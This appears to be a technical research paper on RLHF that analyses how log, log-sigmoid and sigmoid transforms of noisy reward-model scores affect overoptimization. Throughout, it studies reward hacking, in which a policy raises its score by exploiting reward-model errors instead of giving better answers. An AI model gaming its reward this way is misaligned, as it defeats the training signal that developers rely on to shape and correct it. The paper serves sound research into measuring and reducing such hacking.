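# Nonlinear reward transformations, reward model noise and overoptimization

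## Reward models, their errors and the use of curved rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then to imitate example answers that people have written. Neither stage teaches it much about which of two passable answers people would prefer, so developers usually add a third, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgements of the model's answers, fit a reward model that gives any answer a numerical score, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The language model in training is called the policy, and here we treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The true reward is the quality that the score should measure, and nobody observes it during training.

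Some developers pass the reward model's score through a curved function, such as a logarithm, before training on it. The curve is steep for some scores and flat for others, so it changes how much both gains and errors in the score count. Whether this helps or hurts depends on where on the curve the errors fall.

### From comparisons to scores

Writing an ideal answer is slow, and for qualities like tone or safety there may be no single right answer. Comparing two answers is easier, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field for statisticians. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked who was president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.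 Some systems now use another language model to make the comparison, which costs much less than using human annotators.

The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are responses, r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. To fit r, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each pair this means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

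A policy that chased this score without restraint could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from the model it started from, π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used to train on preferences without a separate reward model:

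π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimum multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its score divided by β, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 1, a response that scores 2.3 points above another becomes about ten times more likely relative to it than before. With β = 0.5, the factor is about a hundred. The increase is the same whether the response deserves the extra 2.3 points or the reward model gave them by mistake. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) only approximate this optimum, but they shift probabilities in the same direction.

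### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. The number can differ from prompt to prompt. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified because no amount of comparison data can determine it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes the usual remedy, an extra constraint on the scores, but this constraint is a convention and carries no information about quality.

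For a linear reward, adding a function of the prompt does not change the optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues proved. The function is constant for a given prompt, so adding it multiplies every term by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor.

Adding a constant to every Bradley–Terry score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but the constant matters once a curved function is applied. Suppose two responses score 1 and 2, and an equally valid version of the reward model scores them 10 and 11. The gap is 1 in both cases. After taking logarithms, the first gap is 0.69 and the second is 0.10, so the same preference data support two quite different policies. A score of −1 would be equally valid but has no logarithm. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, made this point about every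 non-linear transform of a Bradley–Terry score. They subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the transform. This cancels the arbitrary constant and gives the centred score, written z.

Centring also introduces error, though, because subtracting the reference response's score carries the error in that score into every centred score for the prompt. This shared shift doesn't change the differences between the responses' rewards if the reward is linear, but it does if the reward is curved, because it moves all the responses to a different part of the curve.

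### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a learned reward model. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as the better one. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

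"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern now known as overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose it using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and acted like early stopping, although this result might be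 sensitive to training settings.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. If the proxy were instead the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection would partly favour responses with high noise, and the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would not fall. Reward models therefore have at least two kinds of error, random noise and systematic error on unfamiliar responses.

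The pattern also appears in models newer than those of 2022. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it across alignment methods and model sizes. It also occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, a checklist of criteria. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recreated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much more preference data would help. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root increases by about 40% from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they studied. They selected or reweighted sampled responses and trained no policies, so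 the relationship still needs to be tested in full training. If it holds, collecting more labels will not be enough to eliminate reward errors.

Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-N against it can never lower the expected true reward. An error becomes dangerous when it favours some responses over others and optimization can find those responses.

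### Why developers bend the reward

Here, a transform is an increasing function g that developers apply to the score before training. Because g is increasing, it preserves the ranking of responses to a prompt, so best-of-N with a single score returns the same response with or without it. But g changes the gaps between scores, which matter a great deal under the KL-penalised objective because the optimal policy depends on them exponentially.

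One reason to use a curved reward is that improvements in a response have diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but with β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about ten. Training on the logarithm of the win probability raises that ratio by only 1%.

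Another reason to transform rewards is to serve several goals at once. A response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness has the same total raw score as one that beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness, because the excellent score on one goal offsets the poor score on the other. Summing the log-probabilities instead ranks the balanced response higher, since the product of its two probabilities is 1.8 times as large. Wang and colleagues interpret this sum as a logical "and", assuming that the judgements of each goal are independent given the prompt and response.

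In practice, very large rewards can also destabilise PPO, because the critic, a second network trained to predict future reward, has difficulty learning from them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, therefore argue for a bounded reward. They apply a sigmoid to the centred score. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, which is about where the policy's score starts.

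These motives lead to different curves. A transform is concave if its slope falls as the score rises, so a gain at a low score counts for more than an equal gain at a high score.

| Transform | Slope | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(r), for r above 0 | 1/r | 10 (r = 0.1) | 2 (r = 0.5) | 1.1 (r = 0.9) |
| log-sigmoid, log σ(z) | 1 − σ(z) | 0.98 (z = −4) | 0.50 (z = 0) | 0.02 (z = 4) |
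| sigmoid, σ(z) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 0.02 (z = −4) | 0.25 (z = 0) | 0.02 (z = 4) |

The logarithm and the log-sigmoid are concave everywhere. The log-sigmoid is nearly linear well below the reference and nearly flat well above it. The sigmoid is concave only above the reference and flattens at both ends, so differences in reward among very bad responses change its output as little as differences among very good ones. An error in the reward of a very bad response therefore has a large effect under the logarithm or log-sigmoid but little effect under the sigmoid, though reports on "reward shaping" often group the three functions together.

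### Two ways for a score to be wrong

Medical statisticians have a well-developed language for this problem, because much of what they study, such as diet, reaches them only through unreliable reports. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, start from the classical model, which carries over directly:

observed score = true reward + error

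In the classical measurement error model, the error averages zero, has the same variance in every case, is independent of the true value and is drawn anew at each measurement. Each of these assumptions can fail. If the variance differs between cases, the error is heteroscedastic. In diet studies the variance typically grows with the true value, so people who eat more of something report it less precisely. For reward models, the concern is instead that the worst responses have the least reliable scores.

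A reward model's error on a response can be fixed, recurring each time the same model scores that response, or it can be repeat noise, which is new at every scoring. Food diaries contain both kinds of error. Someone who forgets the odd snack makes a different mistake in each diary, so the average of many diaries will be about right. But if someone leaves out alcohol every time, the diaries will agree with one another and all be wrong. Keogh and White point out that repeated measurements cannot reveal how large such person-specific errors are.

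A standard reward model's error on a given response is fixed, because scoring the response again gives the same number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that such a model returns one deterministic score and no measure of its own uncertainty.

AI judges that sample their verdicts have both kinds, and the repeat noise can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same responses 50 times each, and measurement error accounted for between 23% and 42% of the variance in scores. Averages can hide this noise. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the same judge on the same responses, the overall score moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed.

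The fixed part of a judge's error is often larger than the noise between repeated scorings. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three judges and found that scores for the same answer differed two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. This comparison misses any error the three judges share. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, found judges that were highly consistent but wrong, each in its own direction. Averaging k scorings divides the variance of the repeat noise by k (if the draws are independent) but does not reduce the fixed error.

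Under a linear reward, repeat noise mostly slows a policy's learning, because the overly high and overly low scores cancel out over many updates. A fixed error rewards the same flaw every time it appears, so it does not cancel out and the policy can learn to exploit it.

### The hypothesis

The slope of a transform multiplies small errors in the reward just as it multiplies real differences. Under the log-sigmoid, overestimating a response by half a point raises its transformed reward by 0.49 if the response is four points below the reference, but by less than 0.01 if it is four points above. If reward models are least reliable about poor responses, a concave transform gives the most weight to the least reliable scores. The hypothesis is that this increases reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of giving better answers.

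There is also a reasonable case for the opposite view, that concave transforms should reduce hacking. Fu and colleagues report that the low-reward region is relatively safe to optimise and that hacking begins at high rewards. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can distinguish an excellent response from a marginally better one. If the worst errors are at high rewards, a curve that goes flat there removes them from training.

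Large errors at low scores would not be enough to settle the matter, because the curve's slope scales real differences and errors alike. The curve shifts influence from one range of scores to another without making a comparison between two similar responses any more or less trustworthy. Its effect therefore depends on how large the errors are relative to real differences in quality in each range, and on how much of its training the policy spends there. The hypothesis would gain support if errors were larger relative to real differences at low scores than at high ones, if the errors at low scores were mostly fixed rather than random, and if policies trained on a concave reward lost true reward sooner than policies trained on the raw score, compared at the same divergence from the starting model. It would fail if the extra weight on low scores mostly taught policies to stop giving bad answers.

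## Calculation: what a curved function does to a noisy score

How much an error matters at each score can be partly calculated without a training run. The calculation takes a response with a known true reward, adds an error to its score, applies the transform, and compares the result with the transformed error-free score. The numbers in this section are original calculations from the formulas shown, except where the text names a source.

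### Why noise inside a curve does harm

In a regression, the damage from measurement error depends on which variable has the error. Take a study of how blood pressure (the outcome) varies with salt intake (the regressor). *mecor* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021), a guide to software for correcting such errors, gives the standard result for linear models. Random error in the outcome leaves the estimated slope correct on average, because readings that are too high and too low cancel, but random error in the regressor flattens the slope. If the error's variance is a quarter of the regressor's true variance, the estimated slope is only 80% of the true one. When the true relation is a curve, noise in the regressor generally straightens it as well, according to simulations reviewed in *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026).

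Noise in a linear reward acts like measurement error in the outcome variable of a regression. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that independent noise with mean zero leaves the average update unchanged in REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that raises the probability of each sampled action in proportion to the reward that follows. The paper's bound on the extra variance halves when the number of samples doubles. Econometricians have mostly ignored errors in outcomes, as *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable* (2020) observes, perhaps because such errors are so often harmless.

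A transform removes this protection. It makes the score the input to a curved function, like a regressor, so errors that cancelled in the raw score no longer cancel in the output. Liu and colleagues list how reward-model error propagates through optimization among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF. The step that a transform adds before optimization is much easier to analyse.

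### The average and the spread

Let r be a response's true reward and r + e its observed score, where the error e has mean zero and standard deviation s. If the transform g is smooth and the error is small, then

g(r + e) ≈ g(r) + g′(r) · e + ½ · g″(r) · e²

Here g′ is the slope of the transform and g″ its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Averaging over the error removes the middle term, because e averages zero. The last term stays, because e² averages s²:

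average of g(r + e) ≈ g(r) + ½ · g″(r) · s²

standard deviation of g(r + e) ≈ |g′(r)| · s

The term ½ · g″(r) · s² approximates the Jensen bias, which is the average of a curved function minus the function of the average. For a concave transform, g″(r) is negative, so noise lowers the average transformed reward.

For example, a response has a true reward of 1, and the judge gives it 0.7 half the time and 1.3 the other half. The average score is right, but the average logarithm is too low. The logarithms of the two scores are −0.357 and 0.262, which average −0.047, while the logarithm of the true reward is 0. The bias arises because the logarithm drops more from 1 to 0.7 than it rises from 1 to 1.3. The formula approximates this bias as −0.045.

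Gao, Sitharam and Roitberg (2017) prove limits on the bias that do not require the error to be small, in *Bounds on the Jensen gap, and implications for mean-concentrated distributions*. They work through the logarithm of a quantity that averages 1. For this example, their limits put the bias between −0.035 and −0.057. The outer limit, −0.057, depends on the lowest possible score, and its size grows without bound as that score approaches zero. A logarithmic reward can therefore have a very large bias if even a few readings fall near zero.

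The Jensen bias matters for training because it differs between responses. Timor and colleagues also analyse systematic error in the reward and find that it adds its own gradient to every update, which extra samples do not remove. The curve turns part of the otherwise harmless repeat noise into this kind of error. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar bias in language-model training where the noise comes from estimating a quantity from about 16 sampled answers.

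If every response has the same amount of noise, the Jensen bias changes the gaps between average rewards but not their order. Unequal noise can change the order. Suppose response A has a true reward of 1.00 and an error with standard deviation 0.3, while response B has a true reward of 0.97 and an error with standard deviation 0.1. The logarithm of A's score averages about −0.045 and that of B's about −0.036, so B ranks higher although A is better. Economists call this risk aversion and model it with concave functions. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) borrows its transform from that literature to give low rewards more weight, but any concave transform of a noisy score also penalises the noise.

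### The slope multiplies signal and noise alike

To first order, a steep part of the curve does not make scores less reliable. If two similar responses differ by a true amount d, their transformed rewards differ by about g′(r) · d, and the noise in each becomes |g′(r)| · s. The slope cancels when the difference is divided by the noise, so the ratio is d/s with or without the transform.

If two responses have true scores half a point apart, and the reward model scores each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1, it ranks them wrongly 36% of the time. Transforms preserve rankings, so this rate is the same for every transform and everywhere on its curve. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes a related point about multiplying rewards by a constant. When a policy's responses all receive similar rewards, noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and scaling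 up the rewards amplifies the noise too.

A transform changes how much one comparison counts relative to another. Under the log-sigmoid, a small difference in score between two responses about four points below the reference counts about 55 times as much as the same difference four points above it. This can make the overall training signal more or less reliable, depending on where the noise is.

Suppose one change to the policy's parameters would slightly improve both a poor response to prompt A, at z = −4, and a good response to prompt B, at z = 4, by the same true amount d. Training adds the two measured improvements, and the table gives the ratio of the true sum to the noise in the measured sum.

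| Noise in A's measured improvement | Noise in B's measured improvement | Ratio, raw reward | Ratio, log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | d/2 | 1.79 | 1.02 |
| d | d | 1.41 | 1.02 |
| d/2 | d | 1.79 | 2.04 |

The log-sigmoid gives nearly all the weight to the poor response's score. If that score is the noisier of the two, the ratio falls by more than 40%. If the good response's score is noisier, the ratio rises because the worse measurement is the one discarded. With equal noise the ratio still falls, because the log-sigmoid loses almost all the information in the good response's score. A developer might accept this loss if fixing bad answers is worth more than improving good ones.

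The same reweighting happens between the components of a combined reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add an untransformed helpfulness score to a transformed harmlessness score r. Their best-performing transform has slope 2 below a threshold τ and is log(r − τ + 1) above it. Below the threshold, overrating harmlessness by half a point raises the total by one point, as much as overrating helpfulness by one point. If harmlessness is already three points above the threshold, the same half-point error raises the total by only 0.12. Noise in the harmlessness score therefore matters most on responses that the reward model scores as harmful.

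### Three transforms compared

The logarithm and the log-sigmoid are both concave, but noise affects them quite differently. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (Daunizeau, 2017) derives the log-sigmoid's curvature, −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and from it a second-order bias of −½ · σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) · s². The table below compares this bias with those of the logarithm and the sigmoid. The last column divides the bias by the slope to convert it into points on the original score, which shows how much lower or higher an error-free score would have to be to give the same average reward.

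| Transform | True score | Noise after transform | Second-order bias | Equivalent change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(r), s = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.180 | −0.09 |
| | r = 1 | 0.30 | −0.045 | −0.05 |
| | r = 3 | 0.10 | −0.005 | −0.02 |
| log-sigmoid, s = 1 | z = −4 | 0.98 | −0.009 | −0.01 |
| | z = 0 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| | z = 4 | 0.02 | −0.009 | −0.49 |
| sigmoid, s = 1 | z = −4 | 0.02 | +0.009 | +0.48 |
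| | z = 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| | z = 4 | 0.02 | −0.009 | −0.48 |

The logarithm fits the hypothesis well, because both the noise and the bias grow without limit as the true score falls toward zero. At r = 0.5 the formula already underestimates the size of the bias, which is actually −0.22 if the score reads 0.2 or 0.8 equally often. With normally distributed errors, nearly 5% of the readings would be negative and have no logarithm.

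The log-sigmoid fits less well. Its slope never exceeds 1, so it never enlarges a small error. Its bias peaks at the reference, where the curve bends most, and is equally small four points below and four points above. (A developer can restore the overall size of the reward differences by lowering β, so the relative weights matter more than the absolute slope.)

Measured in points of score, the log-sigmoid's bias grows with the score, the opposite of the logarithm's. Noise takes almost nothing from a response far below the reference and about half a point from one far above it. This is because the top of the curve, though nearly flat, still bends strongly relative to its slope. A policy choosing among very good responses would therefore favour those with less noisy scores, but only weakly, because all reward differences there are tiny.

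With the sigmoid, noise raises the average reward of responses that score below the reference and lowers that of responses that score above it, so both averages move towards 0.5. A bad response with a noisy score therefore gets a higher average reward than an equally bad response with a less noisy score. Neither concave function has this defect.

These approximations get worse as the noise grows. For the log-sigmoid with normal errors and s = 1, numerical integration gives a bias of −0.113 at the reference and −0.011 four points either side of it, close to the table. With s = 3, the second-order formula gives −1.13 at the reference, but numerical integration gives −0.70. In Daunizeau's simulations, the relative error of the second-order approximation reaches about 100% at high variances, and he fits a replacement formula with errors of about 5%. For functions with enough derivatives, *Tight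 Bounds for Jensen's Gap with Applications to Variational Inference* (2025) improves the estimate by using higher moments of the error, which reflect how often large errors occur.

Published figures for the sigmoid show the same pattern. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026) integrate it numerically in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*. At z = 1, an error-free score gives 0.7311. With s = 1, the average is 0.6967, a bias of −0.034, while the second-order formula gives −0.045. With a tenth of the variance, the average is 0.7267, a bias of −0.0044, which is close to the formula's −0.0045.

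Holmes and colleagues also state that when a transform is averaged over repeat noise, the slope of the averaged function equals the average of the original slope. With s = 1, the log-sigmoid's slope falls from 0.73 to 0.70 one point below the reference and rises from 0.27 to 0.30 one point above it. Repeat noise therefore makes the log-sigmoid slightly straighter, much as noise in a regressor straightens an estimated curve, so a developer who trains against a noisy judge gets a less curved transform than the one in the code.

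### Functions with a kink

The expansion assumes that the slope changes gradually. Some transforms have a kink, a point where the slope jumps, and there the curvature g″ does not exist. Suppose the slope is a just below the kink and b just above it. For a response exactly at the kink, errors below zero count a times over and errors above zero count b times over, so the bias is

−½ · (a − b) · average of |e|

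For a normal error this is about −0.4 · (a − b) · s. The bias is proportional to s at a kink and to s² at a smooth point, so making the judge ten times more precise cuts the bias tenfold at a kink and a hundredfold at a smooth point. The theorem of Gao, Sitharam and Roitberg covers both cases, with a power of s that depends on how fast the function moves away from its value at the mean.

The transform that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend has such a kink at the threshold, where its slope drops from 2 to 1. With s = 0.3, a response at the threshold has a bias of about −0.14, three times what a plain logarithm gives at r = 1 for the same noise. A full point above the threshold, the bias is about −0.01. A full point below it, the bias is close to zero, because the function is straight there and errors rarely reach the kink. The worst responses therefore have almost no Jensen bias, although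 the slope of 2 doubles their errors.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulates another function with a kink, the maximum of several noisy estimates. When two options are equally good, the average maximum exceeds the true one by 0.14 at a noise level of 0.25 and by 0.57 at a noise level of 1, so the bias grows in proportion to the noise. When one option is better by a full point, the bias is only 0.0009 at a noise level of 0.25. It is still 0.20 at a noise level of 1, because errors that large often push the estimates past the kink, where the worse option gets the higher estimate.

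Kinks also appear in training weights. In robot control, *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) weights each training example by max(Q − V, 0), where Q is the estimated value of an action and V is a baseline. An action exactly as good as the baseline should get no weight, but if the difference has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, such actions get an average weight of about 0.4 · s.

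### Error in the reference score

An error in the reference score shifts every response to the prompt along the curve. If two responses have true centred scores of −1 and 1, the gap between them under the log-sigmoid should be 1.00. It becomes 1.43 if the reward model overrates the reference by a point, and 0.57 if it underrates it by a point. Neither error changes the ranking, but overrating the reference gives the prompt too much weight and underrating it gives the prompt too little. Comparing responses to the same prompt would not reveal the error, because they all share it.

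The effect grows with z. An overrated reference multiplies the slope by 1.01 at z = −4, 1.46 at z = 0 and 2.6 at z = 4. A poor reference estimate therefore hardly affects prompts that the policy answers badly. It mainly changes how soon the training signal fades on prompts that the policy answers well.

Using several responses to set the reference reduces this error. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues use the 85th percentile of 64 sampled scores. If the scores are roughly normal, the percentile taken directly from the sample has a sampling error of about 0.19 times the scores' standard deviation. But noise also spreads the scores out, which makes a high percentile too high on average. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 85th percentile lies 1.16 above the mean instead of 1.04, and drawing more samples does not correct this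 shift of 0.12.

Error in the reference is also less likely to average out than error in a response's score. If a developer computes the reference once per prompt and stores it, even repeat noise becomes a fixed error for the rest of training.

### Repeat noise and fixed error

A single response has a Jensen bias only if there is repeat noise, meaning that the judge gives the same response different scores. Over many scorings, the response's average transformed reward approaches g(r) + ½ · g″(r) · s², and the policy learns from this average.

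Averaging several scores reduces the bias only if it happens before the transform. Averaging four independent scores with s = 1 and then applying the log-sigmoid gives a second-order bias of −0.03 at the reference. Transforming each score before averaging leaves the bias at −0.125 and reduces only the spread. For a linear reward, the order makes no difference. By the variance bound of Timor and colleagues, it also makes no difference whether a developer uses a fixed number of scores to score each response four times or to score four times as many responses once. With a curved reward, only scoring the same response repeatedly reduces the bias.

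With a fixed error, each response has a single transformed reward, g(r + e), rather than an average. The formulas still describe a large group of responses that share a true reward but have different errors. Their transformed rewards average g(r) + ½ · g″(r) · s², with a spread of about |g′(r)| · s. Suppose half the responses at the reference are scored one point too high and half one point too low. Under the log-sigmoid, the overrated half gain 0.38 and the underrated half lose 0.62, for an average change of −0.12. But a policy can learn to produce the overrated half, and it then gains 0.38 from the error, compared with a full point under the raw reward.

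A slope describes only small changes, so calculating the effect of a large fixed error requires the whole curve. A bad response at z = −4 might contain a flaw that the reward model mistakes for excellence, so that it scores 4. This error adds 8 points to the raw reward and 4.0 to the log-sigmoid. The same 8-point error on a response truly at the reference adds only 0.69 to the log-sigmoid, so the error on the bad response counts for nearly six times as much.

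But the transform depends only on the observed score, so the bad response that scores 4 sits on the flat part of the curve with the genuinely excellent ones. Its lead over a correctly scored response at the reference is 4 points under the raw reward and 0.68 under the log-sigmoid. Its lead over a correctly scored response at −4 is 8 points under the raw reward and 4.0 under the log-sigmoid. So how much the log-sigmoid reduces an overrated response's advantage depends on the quality of the other responses the policy could give.

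## Theory: how the error passes into the trained policy

With a transform g and an error e in the score, the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective becomes

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(g(r + e)/β) / Z(x)

With β = 0.5 and the raw score as the reward, overrating a response by half a point multiplies its probability by 2.72 before rescaling, and underrating one by half a point multiplies its probability by 0.37. If two equally good responses start out equally likely and receive these opposite errors, their combined probability before rescaling is 54% higher than it would be with correct scores, even though the errors cancel in their average score.

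### Errors as extra reward

Hahami and colleagues asked what single number should stand in for an uncertain reward. Hahami and colleagues treat the reward of each response as a random variable with mean μ and standard deviation s, and one of their two derivations gives

effective reward = β · log(average of exp(r/β))

For a normal distribution this equals μ + s²/(2β), so greater uncertainty about a response's reward raises its value. They call this the optimistic branch. It comes from a tradition that treats choosing actions as statistical inference. Levine (2018) warns in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that one possible outcome with a very high value dominates the average of exponentials, even if the likely outcomes are terrible. An agent that plans this way seeks risk, because the formula assumes that the agent has some control over its luck.

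The same arithmetic describes plain training on fixed errors, except that s now measures how the errors vary across responses. Among all the responses to a prompt that share a true reward r, the reward model's fixed errors e scatter the scores around r with standard deviation s. Training on the raw score multiplies the total probability of this group by the average of exp((r + e)/β). A group of correctly scored responses would need a true reward of r + s²/(2β) to gain as much. The assumption of control is correct here, unlike with random noise, because the policy can learn to write the responses whose errors are favourable.

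With s = 1 and β = 0.5, the errors have the same effect as one extra point of reward and multiply the group's probability by 7.4. With s = 0.5, they have the effect of a quarter of a point and multiply it by 1.6. If two such groups have the same true reward and start out equally likely, the noisier one ends up about 4.5 times as likely as the other. The policy also shifts towards overrated responses within each group, which raises the average error from zero to s²/β, or two points in the noisier group.

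Repeat noise, which averages out, has no such effect on a raw reward.

The second derivation of Hahami and colleagues introduces an adversary that can choose a worse distribution of rewards but incurs a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the original. The effective reward is then −β · log(average of exp(−r/β)), or μ − s²/(2β) for a normal distribution. Both derivations give an effective reward that approaches the mean as β grows, while the pessimistic version approaches the worst reward considered possible as β shrinks. The adversary and the policy could have different values of β, but the paper sets them equal for simplicity. Subtracting s²/(2β) from each score would exactly cancel the gain from normally distributed fixed errors, but penalties on uncertainty are difficult to use in practice because a developer would need to know s for every kind of response.

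### Adding the curve

The effect of a transform follows from the same formula. The criterion below and the numerical examples in the rest of the section are original calculations, except where the text names a source. For small errors, β times the log of an average exponential is roughly the mean plus the variance divided by 2β. With the mean and spread already calculated for a noisy transformed reward, this gives

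effective transformed reward ≈ g(r) + (s²/2) · (g″(r) + g′(r)²/β)

The term with g″ is the Jensen bias. The term with g′² arises because the policy selects overrated responses. It is always positive and grows with the square of the slope. Repeat noise contributes only the Jensen bias.

Dividing by the slope converts the shift into points of true reward:

noise pull ≈ (s²/2) · (g′(r)/β + g″(r)/g′(r))

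This is the amount by which a noisy group's true reward seems to rise. For the raw reward it is s²/(2β). At the same β, a transform therefore strengthens the pull wherever

g′ + β · g″/g′ > 1

The logarithm meets this condition for r below 1 − β. This follows from the policy, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(log(r)/β), or r raised to the power 1/β. When β = 1, that factor is the score itself, so errors average out and don't pull the policy toward overrated responses. When β = 0.1, it is the tenth power of the score, and a few overrated responses outweigh many underrated ones.

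The log-sigmoid never meets the condition, because its slope is at most 1 and its curvature is negative. At equal β, the pull toward responses with noisier scores is therefore always weaker than with the raw reward. Above z = −ln β the pull reverses, so the policy prefers responses with less noisy scores. For β = 0.1, this threshold is 2.3 points above the reference.

The table takes s = β = 0.1.

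| Reward | Response | Slope | Noise pull, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw score | any | 1 | 0.050 |
| log(r) | r = 0.5 | 2 | 0.090 |
| | r = 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| | r = 3 | 0.33 | 0.015 |
| log-sigmoid | z = −4 | 0.98 | 0.049 |
| | z = 0 | 0.50 | 0.0225 |
| | z = 4 | 0.02 | −0.004 |
| sigmoid | z = −4 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| | z = 0 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| | z = 4 | 0.02 | −0.004 |

The hypothesis that concave transforms encourage hacking holds here for the logarithm, but only at low scores. It also holds for the transform of Maura-Rivero and colleagues below its threshold, where a slope of 2 doubles the pull to 0.100. The log-sigmoid leaves the pull almost unchanged among poor responses and removes it among good ones. The sigmoid weakens the pull everywhere, but among poor responses it weakens the reward for real improvement just as much.

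This analysis compares responses to the same prompt. Z(x) normalizes the probabilities for each prompt separately, so at the exact optimum a group of responses with noisy rewards can gain probability only from other responses to that prompt.

### Rare and large errors

For normal errors and a raw reward, s²/(2β) is exact for any s. For a nonlinear transformation, it is an approximation that holds only when the error times the slope is small compared with β, which is a much stricter condition than a small error. For the logarithm at r = 0.5 in the table, the error times the slope is twice β, and the formula gives a pull of 0.09 when the exact value is about 0.07. Using exact values lowers the point below which the logarithm is worse than the raw reward from 0.9 to a little over 0.8.

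Lopsided errors cause much bigger discrepancies. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of a group correctly and overrates the other 1% by a full point. With β = 0.1 and a raw reward, an estimate from the mean and variance puts the effect of the errors at 0.06 points, but the exact figure is 0.54. The rest comes from the higher-order terms in the expansion that Hahami and colleagues give. Skewness is divided by 6β² and the next term by 24β³, so a small β magnifies the features of the error distribution that the variance leaves out. If the errors have heavy enough tails, the average of exponentials is infinite and the expansion fails.

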